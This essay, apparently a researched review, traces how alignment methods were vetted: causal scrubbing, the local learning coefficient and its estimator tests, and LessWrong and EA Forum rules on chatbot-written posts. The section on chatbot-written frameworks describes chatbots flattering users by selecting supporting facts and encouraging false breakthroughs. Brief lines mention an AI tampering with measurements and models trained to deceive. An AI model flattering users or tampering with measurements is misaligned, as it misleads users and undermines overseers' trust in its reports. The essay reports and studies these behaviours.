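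Six months after the release of causal scrubbing, *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) found that each method accepts some explanations that another rejects. Garriga-Alonso had also co-authored causal scrubbing.

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the answer unchanged, while causal abstraction also makes swaps that should change it and checks that it changes as predicted. In the three-number example, if only A's check succeeds, replacing A's activation with one from an input that starts with 2 should turn "true" into "false". Causal scrubbing always accepts the empty explanation in which everything matters, but swaps like this one catch it.

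Causal scrubbing is also stricter in that it treats every path through the network separately. This lets it combine more inputs in one run, but the computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

The Stanford researchers had also compared outputs one input at a time since 2021, which prevents the cancellation that Scheurer and colleagues found. A reviewer who knew that work might have suggested the same precaution before Redwood released its results. A forum reader made the connection only after publication, and the detailed comparison took another six months.

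### Who used it, and what its authors concluded

Variengien, who had helped to describe a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, made the most revealing use of causal scrubbing by testing that description. The circuit helps the model complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a drink to" with "Anna". The original paper reported that the circuit accounted for 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Under causal scrubbing, the figure was 50%, and it was 22% with a more specific explanation.

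Resampled activations are more disruptive than averages, and causal scrubbing also restricts the paths between components, so the lower figures partly reflect a harder test. They also varied widely between sentences, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points for the first figure. Variengien became less confident in the explanation but did not strongly doubt the paper's claims.

Others used causal scrubbing mainly on very small models. One commenter found that an explanation of how a network does modular arithmetic held up well, and two researchers used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. The method also inspired ACDC, a program that searches a network for the connections that matter for a task.

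According to LessWrong's *Causal Scrubbing* page, the main post had 206 karma and 35 comments about two years after its release. The two posts giving the detailed results had 34 karma each, and the one on induction heads had a single comment. Most readers apparently engaged with the proposal rather than the evidence for it.

A few months after the release, one author wrote that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret the scores. The author could not say whether an explanation that scored 50% was mostly right with minor gaps or basically wrong. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote Redwood Research's main post, later reviewed the work in that post's comments. He still considered it a solid contribution and thought its measure was the most reasonable one available. But he thought its main achievement was showing how incomplete the existing explanations were, which had helped persuade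 Redwood to stop working on interpretability.

Shlegeris now doubted that anyone could produce very faithful explanations of realistic models, which made measuring their faithfulness less important to him. He advised researchers to judge a technique by whether it helps with a practical task, such as detecting when an AI has tampered with a measurement. Google DeepMind's team later applied a similar standard when it compared sparse autoencoders with simple probes.

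### What replaced it

No single test became standard. In August 2024, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field, found that most interpretability studies still used ad hoc evaluations, the problem Redwood had set out to solve. Later that year, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* offered formal statistical tests and software for checking circuits. Removing 20% of the connections from two published circuits had little effect on how well they imitated the full model, so the original descriptions had included parts that hardly mattered.

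Theoretical work still draws on causal scrubbing. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) includes it among the methods it brings into one mathematical framework. An undated set of validation tools, Mechanistic Validity's *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, has a script for it. Neither source shows that many researchers still run the test.

### Did the choice of a forum matter?

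Shlegeris gave three reasons for the low uptake: the method was moderately annoying to implement, it made researchers' explanations look bad, and researchers in the field were not very interested in checking whether their explanations were faithful. None of these depends directly on where Redwood published. Academic researchers could also find the work, since Geiger and colleagues covered it in a journal article.

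Formal publication might still have helped with the first reason. Redwood had no public code at release. When it did share some, a team member advised people to write their own, because learning to use Redwood's probably wasn't worth the trouble. Conference reviewers might have asked for usable code and for the constant-guess baseline, although they often accept work without them. A journal would have been slow. Geiger and colleagues submitted their article in January 2023, and it appeared in May 2025, long after Redwood had moved on.

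Surveying researchers who published circuits in 2023 and 2024 about whether they had known of causal scrubbing and, if so, why they had not used it could help separate these explanations. The forum was probably the obstacle if those outside the alignment community had never heard of the method, but probably not if most researchers had rejected it as too laborious or too harsh. Another approach would be to find methods that began as forum posts and later became conference papers, and check whether outsiders started using them only after the conference papers appeared. Comparing causal scrubbing with causal abstraction would not be enough on its own, because the Stanford researchers kept developing causal abstraction for years, while Redwood stopped developing causal scrubbing within months.

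## The local learning coefficient and its unfamiliar mathematics

The local learning coefficient is harder to vet than causal scrubbing, where anyone with some patience can work through an example by hand. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that uses algebraic geometry few alignment researchers have studied. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe introduced the original learning coefficient in 2001. About twenty years later, a group around Daniel Murfet at the University of Melbourne began applying the theory to neural networks. Their local version is meant to measure how complex a trained network is at one setting of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

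Even the theory's critics accept Watanabe's theorems, but they dispute what the theorems imply for real networks. Others have tested whether researchers can compute the coefficient accurately.

### How quickly the good settings run out

Suppose training ends at a setting w*, and someone will accept a slightly higher loss, by up to ε. Some of the settings around w* are then good enough, and together they fill a volume V(ε). The volume shrinks as the tolerance ε falls, and the local learning coefficient, λ, describes how fast:

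V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

The constant c matters less and less as ε gets smaller.

If a model has one parameter, w, and its loss is w², the loss stays below a tolerance ε when w is between −√ε and √ε. The "volume" of good settings is then a length of 2ε^(1/2), and λ is the exponent, 1/2. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the length is 2ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. When ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the length shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02 for w², but only from about 0.63 to 0.2 for w⁴. The second minimum is flatter, so a good setting needs less precision. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) describes λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify a good setting each time the tolerance halves.

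In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, all of which matter, the local learning coefficient λ is d/2. Neural networks are "singular", meaning that many parameter settings compute the same function, and this can make λ much smaller than d/2.

Redundancy does not always lower λ, however. Suppose the loss is (w₁w₂)², which is zero whenever either parameter is zero. The zero-loss settings form a cross, and the volume of low-loss settings around its centre shrinks roughly as ε^(1/2) × log(1/ε). λ is therefore 1/2, the same as for the one-parameter loss w², and the redundancy only adds the logarithm. The full definition includes a second number, the multiplicity, to account for such logarithms. It is 2 here and 1 for w².

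### Watanabe's formula and the estimator

The coefficient matters because of a result about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives every setting some weight, and then increases the weight of settings that predict the data well. Watanabe's formula approximates the total weight of the region around w*:

F ≈ nL(w*) + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L(w*) is the average loss on them, and log is the natural logarithm. F, the "free energy", is minus the logarithm of the region's total weight, so the learner gives more weight to regions with lower F.

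Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.100 and a λ of 100, while solution B has a loss of 0.101 and a λ of 60. With 10,000 examples, F is about 1,921 for A and 1,563 for B, so the learner favors B, which is simpler but slightly less accurate. With a million examples, F is about 101,382 for A and 101,829 for B, so the learner favors A.

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a network with millions of parameters. Lau and colleagues therefore estimate λ by disturbing the network slightly and seeing how much its loss rises:

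λ̂ = nβ × (average L(w) over the samples − L(w*)), where β = 1/log n

The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which starts at w* and takes thousands of small steps. Each step combines a move towards lower loss, random noise and a pull back towards w*. The user chooses the step size and the strength of the pull, γ. If n is 10,000, nβ is about 1,086, so an average rise in loss of 0.05 gives an estimate of about 54.

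With perfect sampling and no pull, the average loss in the two one-parameter cases is 1/(2nβ) for w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴, so the formula gives exactly the right answers, 1/2 and 1/4. The pull introduces an error. For w², the estimate becomes nβ/(2nβ + γ), which is 1/3 instead of 1/2 when γ equals nβ. Lau and colleagues recommend a weak pull. They conjecture that the version with the pull still estimates the true λ under suitable conditions, but have not proved it.

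### Forum posts, lectures and code

Alignment researchers learned of the theory mainly through two forum introductions in 2023, one of them a multi-part sequence, and a summit that June. The summit included a meeting in Berkeley and recorded lectures. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet said his group had studied the theory for three or four years, at first to understand deep learning and more recently for alignment. Some of the people involved formed Timaeus, a research organisation that maintains the code library devinterp, which includes the estimator.

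The forum posts let readers work through small cases and argue about them. In *My impression of singular learning theory*, a forum user argued by counting instead of geometry that a learner is more likely to find a function if many of the possible settings compute it. The user asked what the heavier mathematics added. Someone replied that the volume definition needs only calculus, and that the algebraic geometry is for calculating λ exactly. Two people then discussed a cross-shaped loss like the one above for several comments before agreeing that settings near its centre are favoured. The user still doubted that this helped to predict anything about networks, and argued that if smoothness were essential to generalisation, networks should have generalised worse as engineers stored parameters less precisely, but they had not.

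The lectures let viewers follow the derivations, and people at the summit could question the speakers. The lectures conveyed the theory's limits less well. Murfet later said he had met people, at Berkeley and elsewhere, who believed the theory had explained more than it had.

A programmer who knows no algebraic geometry can use the library to run the estimator on w² and w⁴, where the answers are known, and then change the settings to see whether the estimates hold. These tests can expose a bad sampler, but they cannot settle the main dispute, which was whether λ should be called complexity.

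### Does the theory explain generalisation?

Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, attended the summit and published his objections almost six months later in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). He first asked why training a large network usually finds a function that does well on new data, when most of the functions that fit its training data would do badly. He thought the reason must be a bias towards simple functions, so a theory of generalisation has to explain where that bias comes from.

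He accepted that a Bayesian learner with enough data favours settings with a low λ. But he denied that a low λ has to mean a simple function. His example was a model with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The functions f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ both perfectly fit a single data point at x = 1, y = 1. The constant is simpler, but Skalse claimed that x⁴ has the lower λ, because more of the other parameters can vary without changing the function. He concluded that the theory explains generalisation only with the added assumption that low λ goes with simplicity in neural networks. He thought this assumption was probably true, but that anyone who made such assumptions no longer needed the theory.

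The example needs a correction. When either solution is taken as the true function, each of the five coefficients contributes exactly 1/2 to λ, because a product of parameters that must equal zero counts like a single parameter, as in the cross. Both solutions have a λ of 5/2, but the multiplicity is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant. A Bayesian learner still favours x⁴, but the advantage grows only with a power of log n. Murfet was at first unsure which solution had the lower λ, and the two of them then discussed the principle without calculating λ.

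The principle survives, and Lau and colleagues later gave a cleaner example in an appendix that responds to Skalse. Their model has one parameter, w, between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x)

Here f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 0, where the model computes the lookup table, the loss grows as w¹⁶, so λ is 1/16. Near w = 1, where it computes the simple function, the loss grows as (w − 1)² and λ is 1/2, so the lookup table has the lower coefficient. Lau and colleagues agreed that explaining networks' bias toward simplicity by a bias toward low λ would be "tautological".

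Murfet separated two questions. The first is how a model with so many parameters can generalise at all, and he thought the theory came close to answering it. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on the data people care about, and he agreed that the theory was far from answering it. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. Murfet also accepted that some of the forum introductions could mislead. One title claimed that the theory showed why neural networks obey Occam's razor, although the post itself was more careful. Its author defended the title, saying that hardly anyone had heard of the theory at the time and that a post had to attract attention first.

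Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, defended the theory more firmly. Skalse had written that it ignores both the prior and the way parameters map to functions. Forré pointed out that λ depends on both, and that a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data is about λ/n, where n is the number of training examples. If λ is 60 and n is 10,000, the expected error is about 0.006. This is a real result about generalisation, but researchers have to supply the model, and the theory gives no general reason why λ should be small for the networks and data they use.

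Another commenter argued that learning should favour functions that small networks can compute. Suppose a network with three neurons generated the data, and a network with four neurons is learning it. The learner has a spare neuron, so it can represent the true function in more ways, and λ is lower. Skalse asked whether the commenter was simply assuming that the networks' bias matches the world. The commenter replied that the only assumption was that small networks describe the world well. Elsewhere on the forum, someone argued that the prior already contains the bias that the theory seems to derive, because a prior spread evenly over parameter settings gives most weight to functions that many settings compute.

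Skalse's own explanation also failed to show what makes neural networks special. He attributed generalisation to a strong bias towards simple functions in how networks turn parameters into functions. But a commenter used a rough argument to show that any simple rule for turning parameters into functions is biased against very complex ones. That includes the rule for polynomials, which often generalise badly.

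The debate changed the paper but not everything else written about the theory. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (September 2025), Jesse Hoogland, who works at Timaeus and wrote one of the 2023 introductions, compared the theory to the science that made steam engines safer. A summary published with the transcript still states that the theory "explains why neural networks generalize".

### Finite data and gradient descent

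Watanabe's formula holds as the amount of data goes to infinity. Skalse found this limit uninteresting, because classical theory already guarantees good generalisation with enough data. He also doubted that the most singular points would dominate in practice, since the theory assumes a very smooth loss and many networks do not have one. With a loss of (xy)², the perfect settings form a cross, and the region of low loss around them widens towards the centre. If the loss is instead the smaller of |x| and |y|, the perfect settings form the same cross, but the low-loss region has arms of constant width, so a random walk has no special reason to stay near the centre.

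Murfet answered that experiments would have to settle whether the infinite-data formula is useful, and that the formula had worked surprisingly well in a toy model with little data.

Networks also learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, rather than by Bayesian updating. Skalse, unlike most critics, was not troubled by this, because he thought experiments had shown the two to be similar. Murfet thought the gap was larger. Another commenter pointed out that networks sometimes memorise their training examples even though a more general solution exists, which is hard to explain if training behaves like Bayesian sampling. Lau and colleagues note that the link between λ and a learner's biases is proved only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect it also holds for gradient descent.

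*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studies grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and much later suddenly starts to do well on new data. The paper uses the theory to predict which solution a Bayesian learner would prefer, but relies on experiments to find when training moves from the memorising solution to the generalising one.

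Dmitry Vaintrob, who has used the estimator in his own research, developed the objection about finite data in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. The theory describes the limit in which data grows while the number of parameters stays fixed, but real networks have so many parameters that reaching this limit might, in the worst case, require an exponentially large amount of data. The theory also requires exact singularities, which the slightest imperfection in the data or architecture can remove.

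If the loss in the w⁴ example is changed to w⁴ + 0.0001w², λ becomes 1/2, because the second term dominates when w is tiny. But it dominates only when w is below 0.01 and the loss is below about 0.00000001. At any tolerance a researcher is likely to use, the volume shrinks as if λ were 1/4. The estimator would therefore return about 1/4, which describes the loss well at that scale but is not the quantity in Watanabe's theorem.

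Vaintrob gave two cases closer to practice. In the first, networks learn to add numbers on a clock face, and a different theory, drawn from physics, predicts the free energy well without any singularity. In the second, a product of two smaller matrices approximates a network's weight matrix. Singular learning theory would treat the weight matrix's smaller components as exactly zero and the rest as clearly larger. In real networks, however, the sizes decline gradually, and Vaintrob says the theory's prediction fails badly.

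He accepted that worst-case warnings of this kind often do not matter. He admired much of the experimental work, and proposed describing its results in physics terms that do not depend on singularities, such as "heat capacity". On this view, the estimator measures something useful, but the theorem does not guarantee what that quantity is.

### Checks against known answers

The largest test of the estimator uses deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in turn. The mathematician Miki Aoyagi had already derived the exact coefficients for these networks. Lau and colleagues generated random networks of six sizes, from about a thousand parameters to 100 million, with about 100 networks at each of the smaller sizes and 54 at the largest. On their charts, the estimates closely follow the exact values.

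This is better evidence than most of the measures in earlier sections had, because nobody knows the true features of a language model or the true length of task that an AI can complete. But Lau and colleagues had adjusted the sampler separately for each size, with the right answers available. They plotted the errors but gave no average in the text. Also, Aoyagi's values are minimums over all the perfect settings of a network, while the estimates came from settings chosen at random. Lau and colleagues expected the two to agree but were not certain.

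For other networks, they could check only whether the estimates were reasonable. In an image classifier, training choices that improved accuracy on new images also lowered the estimate. In a network with 1.9 million parameters that reads handwritten digits, the estimates were around 1,000 and varied little over 80 training runs. That shows the estimates are reliable, but they could still be wrong, because a sampler that always stopped too early could be just as consistent.

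The main danger is choosing bad settings. Steps that are too small or too few make the estimates too low, while steps that are too large can make them too high or crash the calculation. Lau and colleagues suggest monitoring an "acceptance" score, which falls when the steps cause numerical errors. But they mistakenly advise increasing the step size when the score is low, instead of decreasing it. The mistake is in an appendix to their preprint, and conference reviewers often do not have to read appendices.

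Later papers from the same circle openly acknowledged these problems. *From Global to Local* (2025), a comparison of samplers by Rohan Hitchcock and Hoogland, found that the standard sampler can return plausible but wrong estimates without obvious warning. An adaptive version was less sensitive to step size and failed visibly when the steps were too large. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) notes that researchers often use a different β from the theoretical one because the sampler then behaves better. Watanabe's results allow this within limits. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which extends the coefficient to reinforcement learning, the standard estimator probably has a bias that depends on step size, even with unlimited sampling.

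*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes a common way to choose the settings. The researchers tried many step sizes on a few networks and looked for a range where the estimate hardly changed. This guards against an unlucky choice, but a stable estimate can still be wrong.

### Stages in the training of small transformers

The best-known use of the coefficient is to divide training into stages. Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues tracked λ while training a transformer (the kind of network behind modern chatbots) with about three million parameters. They placed the stage boundaries where the estimates levelled off, and found five stages. The model first learned common word pairs, then longer phrases. Later it formed the two kinds of attention head that make up the induction circuit, which Redwood had tested with causal scrubbing. A second small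 transformer, trained to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input, also went through five stages.

The estimates do not need to be exact for this purpose, as long as their errors stay roughly constant during training. But sampler settings that suit an early version of a network may not suit a later one, so the sampler could cause a bend in the curve. The team compared the stages with separate evidence from the model's behaviour and internal structure, which makes this explanation unlikely for the largest changes. The match is less convincing for small changes, because a researcher who examines enough behaviours will probably find one that changes at about the right time.

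*Patterning* (2026) treats the coefficient as something to change as well as measure, in order to influence which solution a network learns. Errors matter more in this use because training towards a wrong estimate may produce a different network from the one intended, whereas reading a wrong estimate may lead a researcher to misdescribe an existing network.

### Tests from outside the group

Three years after the preprint, researchers at Sorbonne University and the French institute Inria tested the estimator against new exact answers. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, developed an algorithm that calculates λ exactly for many models with two parameters. They applied it to small networks that reuse the same weights in every layer and raise numbers to a power between layers. They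 then ran the estimator from Timaeus's library on the same networks. With squaring between the layers, the results were:

| Layers | Exact λ | Estimated λ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

Every estimate was too low. The estimates for cubes and fourth powers were also all too low, except for some deeper networks where the calculation failed or there was no exact value to compare against.

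Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used the same settings throughout and warned that the estimator is sensitive to them. The settings suggest a likely cause. Each chain took 10,000 steps with noise of variance 0.00001 per step, so noise alone would move a parameter by about √(10,000 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.3. In the five-layer network, the loss grows roughly as the 62nd power of the parameters, so it stays close to zero in a wide area around the starting point. Many chains may have ended before reaching the region where the loss starts to rise. If so, longer chains would give higher estimates, which anyone with the library could check.

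Even these estimates put the five networks in the right order, which supports Lau and colleagues' advice to compare similar models rather than rely on single values. But the sizes of the differences were badly wrong. The true coefficient falls by a factor of 31 from one layer to five, while the estimate falls by a factor of more than 100.

Cullen and colleagues, who work in Pisa, London, Oxford and Dresden, also found that estimates for one trained model varied by orders of magnitude with the sampler's settings. With suitable settings, the coefficient still tracked the onset of generalisation. They derived exact formulas too, for networks with one hidden layer that squares its inputs. For addition on a clock face with p positions, each hidden neuron has 3p weights. One of these is redundant, because doubling the neuron's input weights and dividing its output weights by four changes nothing.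 In the typical case, a network with K hidden neurons therefore has:

λ = K(3p − 1)/2

With 53 positions and 100 neurons, that is 7,900, slightly less than the 7,950 for a model with no redundancy. Symmetries of this kind hardly lower λ, which fits Vaintrob's point that their effect is far too small to explain most measured values. For example, the estimate for the digit reader is about 1,000, but a model with its 1.9 million parameters and no redundancy would have a λ of over 900,000. Special solutions that use fewer distinct neurons can have much lower coefficients, and a sampler that stops early would also make λ look low. We can't tell from the estimate alone which explanation is right.

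Other mathematicians have added exact results that future tests could use. In November, Graziani showed in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) that for some points in polynomial networks, λ is half the number of parameters left after subtracting the architecture's symmetries. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper limits on λ. An estimate above such a limit must be wrong, but the limits cannot reveal underestimates like those found in the French tests.

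Peer review came after most of the discussion. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, published Lau and colleagues' paper in 2025, two years after the preprint. A machine-learning journal published the work on training stages the same year. By then, Skalse's post had led Lau and colleagues to state what the coefficient does not measure.

The founding group and people close to it still did much of the testing. They ran the large trial on deep linear networks and the comparison of samplers, and found the stages in transformers. An early paper on applying the estimator to large networks, *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024), thanks Murfet and his colleague Susan Wei for advice. The outside checks from France and from Cullen's team were stricter in some ways, because they included new exact formulas, but they covered only small networks that raise numbers to a power.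 Neither repeated the transformer experiments, where no exact values exist and the choice of sampler settings is hardest to check.

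## Frameworks written with chatbots and the forums' filters

Few alignment researchers knew the mathematics behind the local learning coefficient, but specialists had already checked its main theorems. Since 2025, forums have also received many frameworks that look equally technical and that people developed in long conversations with a chatbot. Moderators don't have time to check each one, so LessWrong rejects many posts because they appear to be machine-written. The Effective Altruism Forum labels such posts and mostly lets readers judge them.

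### What people submit

In *Raemon's Shortform*, LessWrong moderator Raemon wrote that by July 2025, 10 to 20 new users a day were announcing that they had discovered an emergent, recursive process while talking to a chatbot. Raemon said their evidence was usually a conversation in which they had got the chatbot to play an AI becoming aware. Chatbots seemed to be recommending LessWrong as a place to post such claims, and another user's quick test supported this. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* reports that one pro-AI subreddit had also quietly banned a number of people who believed they had made an incredible discovery.

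Raemon asked for a post that moderators could show these newcomers, and JustisMills (2025) wrote one, *So You Think You’ve Awoken ChatGPT*. Some of the people it describes think their chatbot has become conscious. Others think they and the chatbot have found a new framework for AI alignment, often one involving evolution or recursion.

A typical rejected submission is *Created a new ethical framework*, by an 18-year-old engineering student. The framework combined objective truth, set theory and "psychological biology". The student supplied the ideas, and Claude and other chatbots wrote them up. The student also reported that the framework had passed stress tests by the most advanced versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT. Other rejected posts make more basic errors, such as adding a quantity of "meaningness" to a number of seconds.

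Chatbots encourage such work partly because of how companies train them. After pre-training, people rate the model's replies, and further training makes highly rated replies more likely. The model also becomes very good at inferring what a particular user would like to hear. If someone writes like a researcher on the verge of a breakthrough, the chatbot tends to reply like an impressed assistant. It can do this without saying anything false, by picking facts that support the user's idea.

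JustisMills thought the result was hard on readers as well as authors, because a paper written with such a chatbot reads much the same whether the idea is valuable or worthless, and people who have read dozens of worthless ones give up when they recognise the style. DaystarEld (2026) adds in *Folie à Machine* that the chatbot helps to build the theory, so the author experiences the process as genuine discovery. One commenter replied that most known cases seemed to date from the time of GPT-4o, an unusually flattering model, and that newer models do this less.

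### How much the forums reject

LessWrong has not published a rejection rate, but in an argument about the policy, one moderator put the number of obviously AI-written posts at about a dozen a day and linked to twelve from the previous twelve hours. The moderators spent 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting them. For a dozen posts, that is 25 to 75 seconds each, which is long enough to recognise a style but too short to check a derivation.

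A critic of the policy concluded that the problem was small after counting 507 accepted posts in February 2026 and only about 12 rejections in six months in which a moderator had personally cited AI writing. That count left out automatic rejections, which were the great majority. If LessWrong also rejected a dozen AI-written posts a day that February, it rejected 336 that month, or about 40% of the accepted posts and AI-writing rejections combined. The true share could be quite different, since the daily rate and the count of accepted posts come from different times. It would certainly be higher among first-time authors alone.

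In 2026, a daily reader of the smaller Effective Altruism Forum complained in *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum* that the forum was getting 15 to 20 posts a day, many of them long, AI-written and by brand-new users.

### LessWrong's rules

LessWrong's moderators had been expecting a flood of newcomers for some time. *LW moderation* (2023) treats each decision to accept or reject a post as a classification problem and argues that the right standard depends on how many newcomers there are. If moderators wrongly accept one bad post in 20, one gets through when there are 20 bad posts a week, and ten get through when there are 200.

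The moderators also began publishing the posts they reject, which few journals do. In *[New] Rejected Content Section*, they explained that they were fallible and often disagreed with one another, and that others should be able to catch their mistakes.

In March 2025, LessWrong adopted its *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*. First-time authors may not include any AI-written text. Under the original rules, established users could get help from AI if they added significant value, checked every claim and vouched for the whole result. A rough guideline was to spend at least one minute per 50 words. Authors also had to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. They could put unedited AI text in a labelled, collapsed section.

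These rules resembled an earlier proposal by Gwern, in *LLM acceptable use policy*, that people must improve any AI-written text before posting it, unless they are posting it to show what an AI wrote. Gwern's version would judge the human contribution. In practice, LessWrong's rule about style became close to a ban on AI-written prose. The moderators enforced it fairly consistently against new users but very inconsistently against established ones.

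In 2026, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* replaced the rules for established users. "LLM output" now includes text that a language model wrote and a person edited, as well as text that a person wrote and a model substantially edited. Authors must put such output, except code, in a visibly different block that names the model. They may still use a model for light editing, or for research if they write up the findings themselves.

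Software now automatically rejects an established user's post if the text outside AI blocks scores too high on an AI detector, as it already did for new users. The moderators also lowered the score that triggers rejection. One moderator called the new policy almost strictly more permissive than the old one, because authors can now publish AI text openly. That is true of the written rules, but enforcement is much stricter for established users who had been ignoring them. A new user's post is still unlikely to be approved if it consists mostly of AI blocks.

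### Standing behind one's words

The moderators' main reason for the 2026 rules is that readers treat a post as testimony. If an author writes "I was surprised by this result", readers believe the author was surprised, and they can ask what the author had expected. If a chatbot wrote the sentence, perhaps nobody was surprised. An author may also find that they don't believe a confident claim the chatbot wrote once someone asks them about it.

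This matters a good deal for new measures, because a sentence such as "the score was stable across settings" is useful only if a person varied the settings and checked the score.

Neel Nanda, who had replicated Anthropic's early work on sparse autoencoders, objected that the definition was too broad. He often dictates a complete draft, has Gemini turn it into prose in his own style, and edits the result. As he read the rules, he would have had to label several of his popular posts as AI output, and he expected readers to skip anything with that label. He proposed that authors instead declare that they stand behind a post as if they had written every word.

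Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, did not trust people to judge this correctly and thought that even well-regarded users had often got it wrong. But he and another moderator were happy with Nanda's posts, which had scored 0.0 on the detector. Critics reasonably complained that posts seemed to be judged in practice by the detector and the moderators' instincts.

Another author in the same discussion unintentionally gave the moderators some support. Two-thirds of the way through dictating a long series, this author was pleased with how Claude had tidied the transcripts, but on rereading found them "basically useless" to anyone else and rewrote nearly every sentence by hand. The author mostly blamed the dictation, which lacked enough detail to explain the ideas, but the tidy prose had hidden the problem even from the author, who was best placed to notice it.

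### Labels on the Effective Altruism Forum

The Effective Altruism Forum first asked authors to disclose AI-written text. Some disclosed trivial uses that didn't need disclosing, while others claimed to have edited a post substantially when they evidently hadn't. On 3 July 2026, the moderators replaced disclosure with automatic labels based on the detector Pangram. A post can now be labelled partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, and the moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI text would get no label. Authors can see the label before they publish and can dispute it.

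A mistake by the detector harms an author less here than on LessWrong because readers can still see the post, but they also have to scroll past everything else. The daily reader complained after the labels began, partly because the labels did not appear on the page listing all the posts. The reader wanted to give newcomers a chance but could no longer find the ones who had written their posts themselves.

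One commenter noted that a human-written post usually takes far longer to write than to read, so its existence is some evidence that the author thought it was worth the trouble. An AI-written post can take longer to read than to produce. Someone else argued that karma would solve the problem, since a post that is hard to assess gets few votes and so few readers see it. But a good post by an unknown author can also get few votes, particularly if readers have stopped opening posts by unknown authors.

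The forum's manager did not think a simple ban on AI writing would work. The manager cited two people who had dictated a good post on animal welfare technology to a language model in detail, and who might otherwise never have written it.

### A guide for people who think they have a breakthrough

When the forums' filters block a post, its author doesn't learn whether the idea is any good. eggsyntax wrote *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* (2025) to help authors find out for themselves. The warning signs can include a long conversation in which the chatbot confirms that the discovery is important, assurances from the chatbot that the author is not crazy, no previous peer-reviewed work in the field, new terminology, and words such as "recursive", "fractal", "quantum" and "coherence".

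eggsyntax offers these signs only as a reason to do some checks, and none of them shows that an idea is wrong. "Coherence" is a legitimate term in alignment research, as the dispute over *The Hot Mess of AI* shows, and many good researchers have no publications.

The first check is a review by a different model. The author opens a new account, or at least turns off the chatbot's memory, and attaches a description of the project without saying whose it is. The author then uses a suggested prompt to ask whether the work is valid and novel, whether the mathematics is right, and whether someone has been fooled. The author should decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer, and should not take a critical review back to the original chatbot, which will probably explain it away.

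Several readers tried the prompt on work they knew to be poor, which amounts to a null control. One submitted a deliberately eccentric essay claiming that ageing extends lifespan. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised it, GPT-5 was more critical, and Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the reader's own opinion. Another reader asked GPT-5 Pro to compare some of the forum's best-known essays with a very long text that several models had written and rewritten. GPT-5 Pro ranked that text first, although a different prompt exposed it as poor.

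eggsyntax had also found Gemini too flattering and planned to stop recommending it. All of these models are now out of date, so the results say little about current ones. Nobody reported the opposite test, in which the prompt is given sound but unconventional work to see how often it wrongly condemns it. JustisMills had warned about this, because a critic that attacks everything is as useless as one that praises everything.

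The second check takes more work. The author states a specific, quantitative hypothesis, designs an experiment that could prove it false, publicly records the prediction and the planned analysis, and only then runs the experiment. For example, someone with a new "deception score" might predict that it will be at least twice as high for ten models trained to deceive as for ten ordinary ones. If the scores are similar and the author switches to a comparison that looks better, readers will notice.

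The guide advises sharing the idea only after both checks, and in the shortest and plainest form possible, with links to the prediction, the data and the AI review.

### Is that the only way to do science?

eggsyntax had written that an idea must go through the second check to qualify as science. Charlie Steiner, a LessWrong user, called this the weakest part of the guide. Scientists also make observations without a hypothesis, build instruments, and find simpler theories that make the same predictions as existing ones. Some propose an experiment and leave others to run it. Steiner also worried that readers would feel the standard was there to exclude them.

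He suggested two other questions. The first is whether the author knows the current state of the field, or at least how to learn it quickly. The second is whether the author has worked hard to make the idea useful to other researchers, for instance by comparing it quantitatively with the best existing theory on data that already exists. These questions fit measurement frameworks better, because the second is close to checking whether a new measure beats a baseline.

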